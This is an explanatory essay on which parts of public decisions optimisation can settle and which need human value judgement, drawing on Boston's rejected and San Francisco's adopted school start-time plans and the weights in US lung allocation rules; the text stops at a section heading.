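# Human and machine strengths in collective decisions: what optimisation can settle and where moral judgement should stay human

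## Which parts of a public decision can be calculated?

A collective decision is made for a whole group and binds every member, including those who disagree with it. Examples include a school board setting the opening hours of a city's schools and a health service ranking patients who are waiting for a kidney. Public bodies increasingly use computers for such work because a program can compare far more options than a committee could discuss. But setting school hours involves both predicting what a timetable will cost and judging how much money a child's sleep is worth. Computers are good at predicting costs. Whether they should help judge what sleep is worth is an older question about values and about who has the right to decide for other people.

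### The steps of a decision

Decision analysis, the study of how to organise hard choices, breaks a decision into steps. *The Science of Decisionmaking* (USDA Forest Service, 2013) lists ten for managers of American forests and grasslands, from framing the problem to monitoring the result. *Add a Little Structure to Your Decision-Making* (Otto and Lee, 2026) uses five: framing the problem, listing objectives, creating alternatives, estimating consequences and working through the trade-offs. Those five are enough for its example, a couple buying a car. A decision that binds strangers needs two more: getting those people to agree to it, or at least accept it, and having somebody answer for it afterwards.

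Framing the problem comes first and limits everything after it. If a city has too few buses to bring every pupil to school at the same hour, some schools must open early. One official may see the problem as too few buses and another as pupils getting too little sleep, and they will propose different remedies. In Otto and Lee's example, a couple comparing cars have nearly settled on a minivan when the wife asks whether people who live in Washington, which has a metro, need a car at all, a question that scoring the cars could not have produced.

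Choosing goals also takes judgement, and people rarely start with a complete list. For *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build mathematical decision models in fields from healthcare to defence. Clients' first accounts of their problem were often vague and sometimes contradictory, and the developers had to draw out the real goals over many meetings. One developer estimated that 99% of the time, the first model lacked something the customer had never mentioned.

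Choosing how to measure a goal can change who benefits, even when the choice looks purely technical. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital tool that predicted patients' need for care from their past healthcare costs. Costs were easy to find in the data but were a poor measure of need, and using them contributed to worse decisions about care for Black patients than for white patients.

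Calculation is most useful for listing options and predicting their effects. Once a city has fixed its goals, a program can generate huge numbers of timetables and estimate what each will cost and which pupils will have to get up at six. The estimates can be wrong, but later events can reveal the errors. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and lower their estimates of benefit, because such appraisals have a proven tendency to be too optimistic.

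Most writers on decision analysis separate predicting outcomes from trading one goal against another. A 2024 paper on bird hunting, *Using the R package popharvest to assess the sustainability of offtake*, leaves scientists to predict outcomes and society, or whoever represents it, to value them. Similarly, *Using decision analysis to support implementation planning in research and practice* (2022), which discusses health programmes, says that decision analysis does not prescribe which consequences to examine or how to value them.

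Otto and Lee disagree, placing both weighting and prediction within the statistician's domain. A statistician can do the calculations and point out when someone's stated priorities contradict their choices. But in the car example, safety becomes the top priority because the couple now have children, and no statistician derived that priority from data. Otto and Lee also advise adjusting both the weights and the predicted consequences until they make sense. This is risky for a public body, because a forecast adjusted until the answer looks right can no longer be used to check that answer.

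Agreement and responsibility can hardly be calculated. A computer can count votes or show that 70% of parents prefer one timetable, but whether 70% is enough to bind the rest depends on the group's rules and on legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to decide. When a timetable goes badly, parents will want a person who can explain the choice and, if necessary, lose office over it.

### Three timetables

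Optimisation means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated goal within stated limits. Suppose the city wants to spend little and to give few pupils an early start, and has three timetables in front of it. Timetable A costs $10 million and gives 6,000 pupils an early start. Timetable B costs $12 million and gives 3,000 an early start. Timetable C costs $13 million and gives 3,500 an early start. (Boston and San Francisco have both faced real versions of this choice, with many more timetables to pick from.)

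A machine can rule out C, which costs more than B and gives more pupils an early start. That leaves A and B, which form the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another. Moving from A to B spares 3,000 pupils an early start and costs another $2 million. The city cannot choose between them just by comparing the columns.

To rank A against B, the machine needs an objective function, the formula that turns each option into the score to be made as high or as low as possible. A simple one adds a charge, *w*, for every early start:

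score = cost + *w* × number of pupils who start early

The lowest score wins. The charge *w* is a weight, a number saying how much one goal counts against another.

| Timetable | Cost | Early starts | Score if *w* = $500 | Score if *w* = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | 6,000 | **$13m** | $16m |
| B | $12m | 3,000 | $13.5m | **$15m** |
| C | $13m | 3,500 | $14.75m | $16.5m |

The city should choose A if the weight *w* is $500 and B if it is $1,000. The two timetables tie when 3,000 times *w* equals the extra $2 million, which puts *w* at about $667. A board that chooses B over A therefore values sparing one pupil an early start at about $667 or more, even if no member has thought of the number. The UK government calls such a figure a switching value, which it defines as the value a key assumption would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. The board can calculate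 this figure, but it can't calculate whether sparing a pupil an early start is worth more or less than that.

Business problems often avoid this difficulty. Lawless and colleagues give the example of a factory that earns $200 on each colour printer and $70 on each black-and-white one. It can make at most 20 colour and 30 black-and-white printers a day, and both kinds need a machine that can handle only 35 printers a day. The best plan is to make 20 colour printers and 15 black-and-white ones, for a profit of $5,050. The $200 and the $70 are weights too, but the company can get them from its accounts, while a city has no accounts that put a price on a child's morning.

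The same judgement can be hidden in a constraint, which is a limit that every acceptable option must respect, such as a budget or a legal right. If the city council caps spending at $11 million, that leaves only A, and if it instead allows no more than 3,200 pupils to start early, that leaves only B. Whoever sets the limit has in effect chosen the timetable without naming a price. The dismissal of C also depends on which goals the city counts. If C has the shortest bus rides and the council adds time on the bus to its goals, C is back on the frontier.

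The form of the formula also limits which timetables can win. Suppose a fourth timetable, D, costs $11.5 million and gives 5,000 pupils an early start. Neither A nor B beats it on both counts, so it belongs on the frontier. Yet no single value of *w* makes D the winner, because it beats A only when *w* is above $1,500 and beats B only when *w* is below $250. A council might still have a good reason to want D. Perhaps the 1,000 pupils who would start early under A but not under D are the youngest in the city, and the council cares a lot about them and little about teenagers. A formula with one flat charge per pupil cannot represent that preference, and the person who wrote it may never have noticed.

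Research can help estimate the missing number. Surveys can measure what parents would pay for a later start, and other studies might estimate how lost sleep affects a pupil's later earnings. The UK government asks officials to put a money value on costs and benefits where they can, and offers techniques for valuing things that have no market price. A council would be foolish to ignore such estimates, but it would still have to decide whether parents' willingness to pay is the right yardstick, given that rich parents can pay more. The government's guidance describes value for money as a "balanced judgement", which also takes into account risk, effects that nobody can price and how gains and losses fall on different groups. Officials may not pick a project solely because it has the highest ratio of benefits to costs.

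In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write that there is "no established science telling us what goal function to optimize for". They also report doubts about whether a society should pursue any single score. Those doubts seem strongest where a formula is meant to cover the whole of a community's life. For a bus timetable, a score with an openly stated weight at least gives people something definite to argue about.

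### Dividing the work

Machines have pulled far ahead of people at calculation within about a year. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the leading AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", and reports that on 20 November 2026 an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of those problems. Three days later Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that joins every point in a network, an optimisation problem that had resisted experts for decades. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated all the main ideas. At the 2026 informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils, an AI system working under the contestants'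 rules scored 535.4 out of 600 against 498.27 for the best human, according to Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Machines still often fail at the hardest work. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI's 372 results of October came from about 4,000 problems that it had posed to its model. One of those results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also shows a limit on calculation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard one does, unless a widely held belief about computing is false.

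All these tasks have an agreed test of success, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its checks. There is no such test for the $667. This is the main support for the division-of-labour thesis, which holds that machines should search the options and predict their effects, because they do this better than people, and that people should choose the goals, set the weights and answer for the outcome. The choices left to people are questions of value, which the members of a group have a right to settle for themselves. The strongest rival view is that a good enough machine should choose the goals too.

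Some defenders of the thesis base it on what machines cannot do. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, define judgement as what people exercise when nobody can describe the objective function in code. In a later conversation, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Agrawal goes further and holds that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. Such claims may not last, because what nobody could code in 2018 is a poor guide to what will need a person in 2030. Lawless and colleagues already list several systems that turn a plain description of a problem into a formal model, using large language models (AI trained on large amounts of text to read, write and reason in ordinary language).

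A proponent of the rival view can grant that the $667 is nowhere in the cost data, but argue that some answers to the question of what sleep is worth are better than others, and that a school board is not especially good at finding them. Board members face re-election, hear mostly from parents with free evenings, and may value a child's sleep at $700 in one district and $70 in the next without noticing. A machine that used the research on sleep, applied the same weight everywhere and did not face re-election might well choose better. A defender of the thesis can reply that machines lack the skill, but that reply gets weaker as they improve. The defender can instead say that residents are entitled to set their own priorities even when they do it badly. No improvement in machines refutes that claim, though it needs its own argument. The thesis also assumes that goals and means can be cleanly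 separated, which the model developers' many meetings with their clients give some reason to doubt.

### Three roles for people

"Leaving the values to people" can mean different arrangements, depending on when people step in. They can set the goals, weights and limits beforehand and then let the machine run. They can require a person to approve, change or reject each output before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Or they can review the results afterwards and reverse what went wrong. British spending decisions, as the UK government describes them, include all three. Officials first establish what decision-makers want to achieve, then compare the options and recommend one to politicians or other decision-makers. After the project has gone ahead, an evaluation of how it turned out informs the next appraisal.

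Setting goals beforehand takes little effort and treats like cases alike, but it relies on people foreseeing what they will care about. The council that forgot to count time on the bus will discover the omission only when the buses run. Having a person approve each decision can catch such mistakes, but this suits a timetable that a city adopts once a year much better than a benefits office with thousands of claims a day, where the approver has perhaps a minute for each. People may also choose to give up this role. In an economic analysis, Agrawal and colleagues show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Review afterwards uses real results instead of forecasts, but it comes too late for the pupils who have already had a year of early mornings, and it achieves nothing unless the reviewers have the power to change the rule.

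None of these roles guarantees final moral authority, which is the right to decide which values prevail in a decision and to revise that choice. A clerk who works with the machine all day and signs off every bus route doesn't have this right. It belongs to the council that set the weight at $700 last year and may set it at $300 next year, even if the council never looks at a route.

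## Why was an optimised school timetable rejected in Boston and adopted in San Francisco?

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent about $120 million taking nearly 30,000 pupils to some 230 schools in 650 buses, according to The Regulatory Review's *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*. Staff planned the routes by hand, and start times had hardly changed since 1990. Changing the times meant changing the routes too, because a bus that drops pupils at one school at 7:30 can then serve another that opens at 8:30. In 2017 the district held a contest for programs that could plan both, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The district used the team's bus routes but abandoned its start times two weeks after publishing them. In 2021 two members of that team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, helped San Francisco plan new start times, which the district adopted.

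### The bus routes

The team's routing method is called BiRD, short for Bi-objective Routing Decomposition. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain that it breaks the problem into four steps:

1. **Assign pupils to stops.** For each school, the program minimises the number of stops plus a weight times the total distance that pupils walk. A high weight sends each child to the nearest stop, and a low one makes some children walk further so that they can share. Every child has a list of permitted stops. For a child who needs collecting at the door, the list has one entry.
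2. **Build routes for each school.** The program joins stops into trips that keep within a maximum riding time, then finds the set of trips that covers every stop with the fewest buses. It makes several plans for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
3. **Choose one plan for each school.** A plan with short trips may use more buses at its own school but free them sooner for the next one. The program therefore picks the plans for all the schools together, aiming for the fewest buses across the city.
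4. **Link the trips.** Each bus gets a full itinerary, morning and afternoon.

The third step accounts for much of the gain. In tests, letting the program choose between two plans per school improved its results by 20% compared with taking the best plan for each school separately.

In Boston the program needed 530 buses, while the planners had used 650. The district cautiously took only 50 off the road in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. Delarue said in Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) that nothing could replace the route managers' work with drivers, principals and parents. The new routes saved the city money without making the average child walk or ride for longer, so families had little reason to object.

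### The start times

Boston has 125 public schools, and the number of possible timetables is far too large for a program to work out the bus routes for each. The MIT team instead estimated in advance how well the bus trips of any two schools would fit together at any two start times. The score of a whole timetable, which should again be as low as possible, is then a sum of charges:

score = sum of *a*(school, time) + sum of *b*(school, time, other school, other time)

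The first sum covers individual schools, and *a* might be high for a high school that opens at 7:15. The second covers pairs of schools, and *b* is high when, for example, one bus could not easily serve both. Both *a* and *b* can combine several goals, with weights that the district sets. The program starts with a timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds their best times while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until the timetable stops improving. On artificial test cases, this method came close to the best possible timetable, though it is not guaranteed to find it.

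When its only goal was to save buses, the program found a timetable that needed just 450. But the district had four main goals, which came from a consultation that began in 2016: to start more high schools after 8:00, to let fewer elementary schools out after 4:00, to give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, and to move money from buses to classrooms. It also wanted the timetable to be fair. Officials and researchers looked at tens of thousands of trade-offs before settling on a plan.

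The plan did very well on the district's own measures. It would have cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* estimates the extra saving at $12 million a year, and Bertsimas and colleagues put it at up to $18 million. The plan would also have shared the popular start times more equally among racial and ethnic groups. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) reports that 39% of white pupils started between 8:00 and 9:00 under the old timetable, a higher share than in any other group. Under the plan, about 54% of pupils in every major group would have done so.

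On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, which governs Boston's schools, unanimously approved a policy that future start times should serve these goals. Families saw the actual times the next day. About 85% of schools would change, with a median shift of one hour, and 17 would open at least two hours earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the changes, and parents packed a committee meeting, carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable.

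### Why Boston's families objected

One explanation is that nobody had shown families what the goals would mean for them. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings. But Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) shows that the district asked people in its survey to rate how much they liked each start time from 1 to 7, and did not ask what they would give up to get it. The answers mostly revealed disagreement. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who did not.

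Joi Ito of MIT's Media Lab co-signed a newspaper article against the plan and later regretted it. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito argues that people who understood what the program was optimising for would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. But Ito reached this view after a meeting with the researchers that the parents did not attend. A family whose five-year-old was moving from a 9:30 start to a 7:15 start understood well enough how the change would affect them. Clearer information can even worsen a conflict. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) argues that the program added to the conflict by making the choices stark.

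Critics also said the change was rushed. Families had nine months to rearrange childcare and working hours. The timetable came out one day after the vote, which an opinion piece in the Bay State Banner, a Boston newspaper, took as proof that officials never meant to listen. Delaying the change would have given families longer to prepare, but small children would still have started school at 7:15.

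The choice of goals explains more. As long as schools share buses, some must open early. The goals favoured later starts for high schools and discouraged late finishes for elementary schools, so the elementary schools had to open early. Karp, the father of a disabled pupil, writes in *BPS Parent* that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would have risen from 6 to 29. None of the four main goals penalised such early starts, and the Bay State Banner piece says that officials never asked parents about them. Boston Magazine's *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times* quotes the petition's author accusing the district of serving "the bus budget".

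The district had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal but preferred the others. Officials could have included it in the formula by adding a penalty to *a* for every time other than a school's present one, and a penalty to *b* for pairs of schools that share many siblings but open at very different times. The Regulatory Review points out that more stability would have meant less equity, because the old times were unfair. The committee could have made that trade-off knowingly. Chang's letter withdrawing the plan, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, says that it caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

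The least flattering explanation for Boston's rejection is that families with good start times defended them. Chang told a mostly white audience that 10% of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino pupils (WGBH, *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students*, 2017). Ito writes that white families made up about 15% of the school population, but nearly everyone in a photograph of the protest was white. Families who were satisfied with the new timetable probably didn't attend.

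The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and a civil-rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, so this explanation is incomplete. They said the burden would fall mostly on families of colour, who were less able to adjust. A parent of five at the same meeting asked who would pay for after-school care. The equal 54% shares don't resolve that objection. They combine pupils of all ages, so they don't show that the plan moved early starts from teenagers to young children. Even a timetable that shares the popular hours equally can do the most harm to parents who can least afford a childminder. The district had promised equity without settling whether that meant equal shares of the popular hours or a fair distribution of the harm.

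Of the four explanations, the choice of goals fits best because it explains why well-off white parents and the NAACP rejected the same plan. Officials had approved goals that sounded reasonable, and many of the goals' flaws became obvious only when families saw a timetable, so it would be unfair to conclude that officials simply chose carelessly.

### San Francisco's method

Before the pandemic, San Francisco's schools opened at 18 or 19 different times, many of them too early under a 2019 California law. The law bars middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) had until July 2022 to comply. In December 2020, its chief of operations contacted Delarue. The account of what followed comes from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches.

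The researchers had concluded from Boston that officials needed to explore the options for themselves. Lian writes in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that officials know the goals and limits but depend on researchers to do the optimisation, while the researchers depend on officials for knowledge of the schools, so each has to wait for the other. An official objects to a timetable, the researchers change the model and run it again, and a week later the official finds something else to object to. In the published version, Lian, Delarue and Martin argue that the key is to reduce this dependence, which they found matters more than making either side work faster.

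The team turned to interactive optimisation, in which people look at good solutions, discover what they dislike about them, and have the program search again. The team first replaced Boston's detailed model of bus costs with a rougher one, which cut the time to produce a timetable from about 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They then generated a few thousand timetables that were "good enough", meaning that none would badly overrun the bus budget. Officials viewed these in a Google spreadsheet, where they could tick boxes to set limits and see the best remaining timetables. Each objection became a new limit or goal for the next search. This method is less precise about buses, but the team learns more about what people want.

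By April 2021 the district had decided that every school would open at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and that many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The study puts the savings from the new times at more than $5 million a year across 133 schools, although the district predicted about $3 million when it announced the change (SFUSD, 2021).

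The evidence about families is weaker. SFUSD (2022) surveyed families and staff only at elementary schools and kindergarten-to-eighth-grade schools, so it missed the high schools, whose pupils the law was mainly meant to help. The study describes a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, but that is probably the number invited, because Patel (2023), in the Georgia Tech analysis *Surprise?*, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of them blank on the main question. Mean satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Asian respondents averaged 3.41, white respondents 3.24, African American respondents 2.98 and American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents 2.90. Adjusting for who had replied hardly changed the overall result.

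Parents' satisfaction depended heavily on the start time their school was given. Those whose school got their first choice gave an average rating of 4.09, compared with 2.73 for their second choice and 1.84 for their third. Ratings were 0.031 points lower for each minute later a school's start moved, or almost a whole point for half an hour. If San Francisco's process had persuaded people to accept a timetable that was bad for them, we would expect to see this among parents who got their third choice, but they were very unhappy.

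### How far the comparison goes

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and that San Francisco's succeeded with tools that let them explore the trade-offs. Martin worked on both projects and helped to build those tools. The cities also differed in several other ways:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
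|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | about 85% | about 62% |
| Median change | one hour | between 15 and 30 minutes |
| Notice to families | nine months | under three months |
| Later start for high schools | the district's choice | required by state law |
| Situation beforehand | the same times for decades | more than a year of disrupted schedules |

The first two San Francisco figures come from the district's breakdown of 127 schools, of which 48 kept their start time and only 15 changed it by an hour or more.

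San Francisco gave families much less warning than Boston did, but this doesn't rule out haste as a cause of Boston's failure, because the pandemic had already disrupted San Francisco families' routines. Delarue called it a chance to "start with a clean slate". Other cities also used the pandemic to change their school schedules. Philadelphia posted an incomplete list of new start times in July 2021, took it down after parents complained, and published a final version within days, according to PhillyVoice's *Philly schools finalize new bell schedule with more than 3 start times* (2021). Most of its high schools were to open at 7:30, against medical advice. If such a clumsy rollout could succeed in 2021, San Francisco might have managed without an interactive tool. The state law also helped, because San Francisco's officials would still have had to change high school start times by the following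 summer if they had withdrawn their plan, while Boston's could end the protests by withdrawing theirs.

It's also unclear how much say San Francisco's families had. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the people who used the tools, while the abstract of the original study and Darden's account mention only policymakers. Boston's officials had also explored thousands of trade-offs, but its families had not, and giving officials better tools does not obviously solve that problem.

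Boston had a powerful optimiser and a large consultation, and its plan was still rejected, so the two together are not enough to get a plan accepted. San Francisco shows that a district can adopt start times that it chose with an optimiser's help. We can't tell from these two cases whether the interactive method made the difference. The smaller changes seem to me a likelier cause than the spreadsheet, although the two may be connected, since officials who can see in seconds what they would give up by keeping changes small are more likely to ask for small changes. A fairer test would compare California districts subject to the same law, some with such a tool and some without.

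### Talking to the optimiser

Researchers still had to build San Francisco's spreadsheet. Drossman and colleagues tested whether a large language model could take over part of the researchers' role by discussing a timetable with someone who knows no mathematics. They used a smaller version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible timetables. Other language models played the principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden formula for scoring timetables but had to talk as a real person might, for example by expressing concern about an earlier start without giving it a numerical weight.

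Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated people got their best possible timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% when they tried to say everything that mattered in a single exchange. This supports repeated discussion, with two large reservations. The hidden formulas existed from the start, whereas real people may work out what they want only as they go along. Each conversation also served just one person, while Boston's problem was that thousands of people wanted different things.

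The map that determines which schools a San Francisco child may apply to is a harder case. The district had found that its old assignment system was not producing the diversity, predictability and community ties it was meant to. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) traces this to the system's assumptions about how families would behave. In December 2020 the school board voted to introduce zones of several schools each from 2026–27, but did not set their boundaries.

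In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo found that no possible map met all of the district's ideal limits, which included exact racial balance between zones, so somebody had to decide which limits to loosen. Their method alternates between drawing maps and collecting reactions to them, and a language model translates what people say into limits that the optimiser can use. Dividing the city into six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved pupils in them, whereas eighteen small zones did more to give children a school within half a mile of home. In an April 2026 talk on the project, also titled *Optimization Meets Participation*, Lo said that the district had so far used the method for "preliminary discussions" about the boundaries.

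## Who sets the moral weights when donated organs are allocated?

In 2024 American hospitals added 3,710 people to the waiting list for a lung and transplanted only 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a national body overseen by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), sets the rules for who goes first. Volunteer doctors and patients on its lung committee draft the rules, and its board votes on them.

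Between 2019 and 2023, OPTN rebuilt the rules for allocating donated lungs. Its lung committee asked people about their priorities before having analysts work out the effects of different weights. Boston's school officials, by contrast, learned what many families cared about only after publishing a timetable.

### From categories to points

According to the review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, patients in the 1990s moved up the lung transplant list mainly by waiting, though those with one especially dangerous disease received 90 days' credit. The lung allocation score replaced this system in 2005. Two thirds of the score was based on urgency (how likely a patient was to die within a year without a transplant) and one third on expected survival in the first year after a transplant.

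But that score ranked patients only within groups. *Identical versus compatible blood typing* describes the first group as patients who had exactly the donor's blood type and were within 250 miles of the donor's hospital. A patient 251 miles away could be close to death and still rank behind everyone in that group.

The new system, which OPTN calls continuous distribution, has no groups. It rates each patient from 0 to 1 on several attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights that applied from the start on 9 March 2023 until May 2026:

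| Attribute | What earns points | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Short expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | Long expected survival, over five years | 25 |
| Difficulty of matching | Blood type (5), antibodies against many donors (5), unusual height (5) | 15 |
| Access for children | Joining the list before the age of 18 | 20 |
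| Past donors | Having given an organ while alive | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the two hospitals | 10 |

The weights are only half of the moral content. The other half lies in the rating scales, which turn a medical fact into points. For patients aged 12 and over, the urgency scale was:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

Here *d* is the number of days in the coming year that the patient can expect to live without a transplant. A patient who can expect to live half the year gets about 4 points, one who can expect a quarter of it gets about 11, and only a patient on the point of death gets the full 25. Points for survival after transplant rise in a straight line, so a patient who can expect half of the five years gets 12.5. The two attributes have equal weights, but the urgency scale gives most of its points to the sickest patients. A straight-line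 urgency scale would have given moderately ill patients more points without changing the weights.

Anyone can use this formula to find out what it trades for what, which partly answers the worry that a points formula hides rationing behind arithmetic. For example, if a 17-year-old is in no danger of dying this year and an adult is the same in every other respect, the adult ranks higher only with an expected survival of less than about 24 days. Some people will think that right and others will be appalled, but under the old groups they had no such number to argue about.

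### What the old rules implied

The committee used three tools to choose the weights. The first, revealed preference analysis, infers the priorities that would explain past decisions. OPTN had years of match runs, the ranked lists of patients that its computers produce for each donor. It hired the research firm RTI International to find the points formula that came closest to the old rules.

*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that under the old rules, distance had a weight of 81%, urgency 7%, blood type 5%, age 4% and survival after transplant 3%. Taken literally, these weights made distance more than eleven times as important as a patient's danger of dying.

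That reading takes the 81% too literally, because the figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and surgeons might never send a lung that far. Over more realistic ranges, distance still had the largest weight, but it was far below 81%, so the weight can't be interpreted without knowing the range it covers. The method also can't separate moral priorities from practical ones, such as limiting the time lungs spend outside the body and the cost of long flights. It was still useful as a baseline, and OPTN kept it as a possible fallback in case people could not agree on anything more ambitious.

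### Comparing goals in pairs

For the second tool, the analytic hierarchy process, people compare goals two at a time. They say which goal matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a participant considers urgency twice as important as access for children and six times as important as a short distance, and considers access for children three times as important as a short distance:

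| | Urgency | Children | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | 1 | 2 | 6 | 60% |
| **Children** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| **Distance** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 10% |

One common way to calculate the weights is to multiply the three numbers in each row, take the cube root, and divide it by the sum of the cube roots for all the rows. The participant's answers are consistent because two times three is six. If the participant had answered 9 instead of 6, the answers would have been inconsistent, and the method would have given compromise weights of 64%, 28% and 8%.

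In the summer of 2020, 196 people judged the relative importance of the six attributes of the lung score. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of them and patients 31%. Most of the patient group had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had, so people still waiting for a lung had little say.

Hospital staff were the only group to rank urgency first. The staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to hospitals, ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When participants split 100% between urgency and survival after transplant, hospital staff gave urgency 56% and the general public gave it 36%. The old score gave it 67%, more than any group wanted.

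With differences like these, the answer depends on who counts as the community. A plain average leans towards the hospital staff, who were the most numerous. Alcorn also gives an average that counts six groups equally, but four of those groups are people who work in transplantation, medicine or research, so the professions get two thirds of the say. Neither average comes close to representing everyone who might one day need a lung, and Alcorn warns the committee that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey".

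It's also doubtful that such scores measure moral conviction. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise. The method treats "strong" on its scale as exactly five times as important, which few people can have meant. Some convictions don't take the form of a ratio. One participant wrote that the sickest patient should come first only if the chances of survival are equal. This makes urgency a tie-breaker, which no set of answers from 1 to 9 can express. Another objected to choosing between urgency and survival, because what matters is the difference between the two, the extra life that a transplant brings. Participants' comments may have been more useful to the committee than their scores.

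### What each weight would do

Neither tool shows what would happen to patients. OPTN committees used to pick a few sets of weights, run them through a slow computer simulation, and try again if they disliked the results. A team from MIT and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that ran OPTN's operations, turned this round, so that the committee could name the outcomes it wanted and get back the weights that came closest. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, describe the method:

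1. Draw many sets of weights at random and simulate the allocation of lungs under each, using records of real patients and donors from 2009 to 2011.
2. For each outcome, such as deaths on the waiting list or the median distance a lung travels, fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the six weights.
3. Use these formulas to find the weights that give the fewest deaths within stated limits. In one example the limits were that lungs should travel no further than under the old rules, that children should get transplants at least as fast, and that gaps between ages, sexes, heights and blood types should not widen.
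4. Tighten or loosen one limit at a time and record how the number of deaths changes.

The second step makes the search fast enough to use during a meeting. Users of an online dashboard could set targets and see the resulting weights within seconds. In one case, they asked for the fewest deaths with a median distance of at most 200 nautical miles, and simulated deaths fell from 1,077 under the old rules to 932.

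The most influential result concerned distance. With a placement-efficiency weight below about 10%, lungs travelled further but hardly any more patients survived. Above 10%, deaths rose quickly. The committee chose 10%. A sharp bend in the curve like this is the most useful result an optimiser can give a divided committee, because members who disagree about how much extra travel is justified to save a life may still choose the same point. If the curve bends gently, they have to settle the disagreement themselves.

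Blood type was such a case. A patient with type O blood can take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type, so type O patients tend to wait longer. The team examined 10,000 random policies and found that raising the weight on hard-to-match blood types gave type O patients more transplants and everyone else fewer. No point on this trade-off curve stood out as the best choice. The committee used the analysis to help justify a fairly low weight of 5% for blood type.

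The limits in the third step involve a moral choice too. Requiring that no gap widen protects groups that already do badly, but it also treats the old system's gaps as acceptable.

Here are the three stages side by side:

| Attribute | Implied by the old rules | 2020 exercise, groups counted equally | Formula from March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
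| Difficulty of matching | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Access for children | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Past donors | none | 11% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 10% |

(The published figures for the exercise add up to 98%.)

The committee treated the exercise as advice, halving the weight for past donors and raising the weights for urgency and survival. When its own members had compared the goals in pairs, they had given urgency 27% and survival 10%, so the final weight for survival is even further from their initial weight than from the weight in the public exercise. Some participants had complained that one year after a transplant was too short a period, and the committee chose five for the new score. A longer period tends to favour younger patients, who have more years to gain.

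### Results and a modelling error

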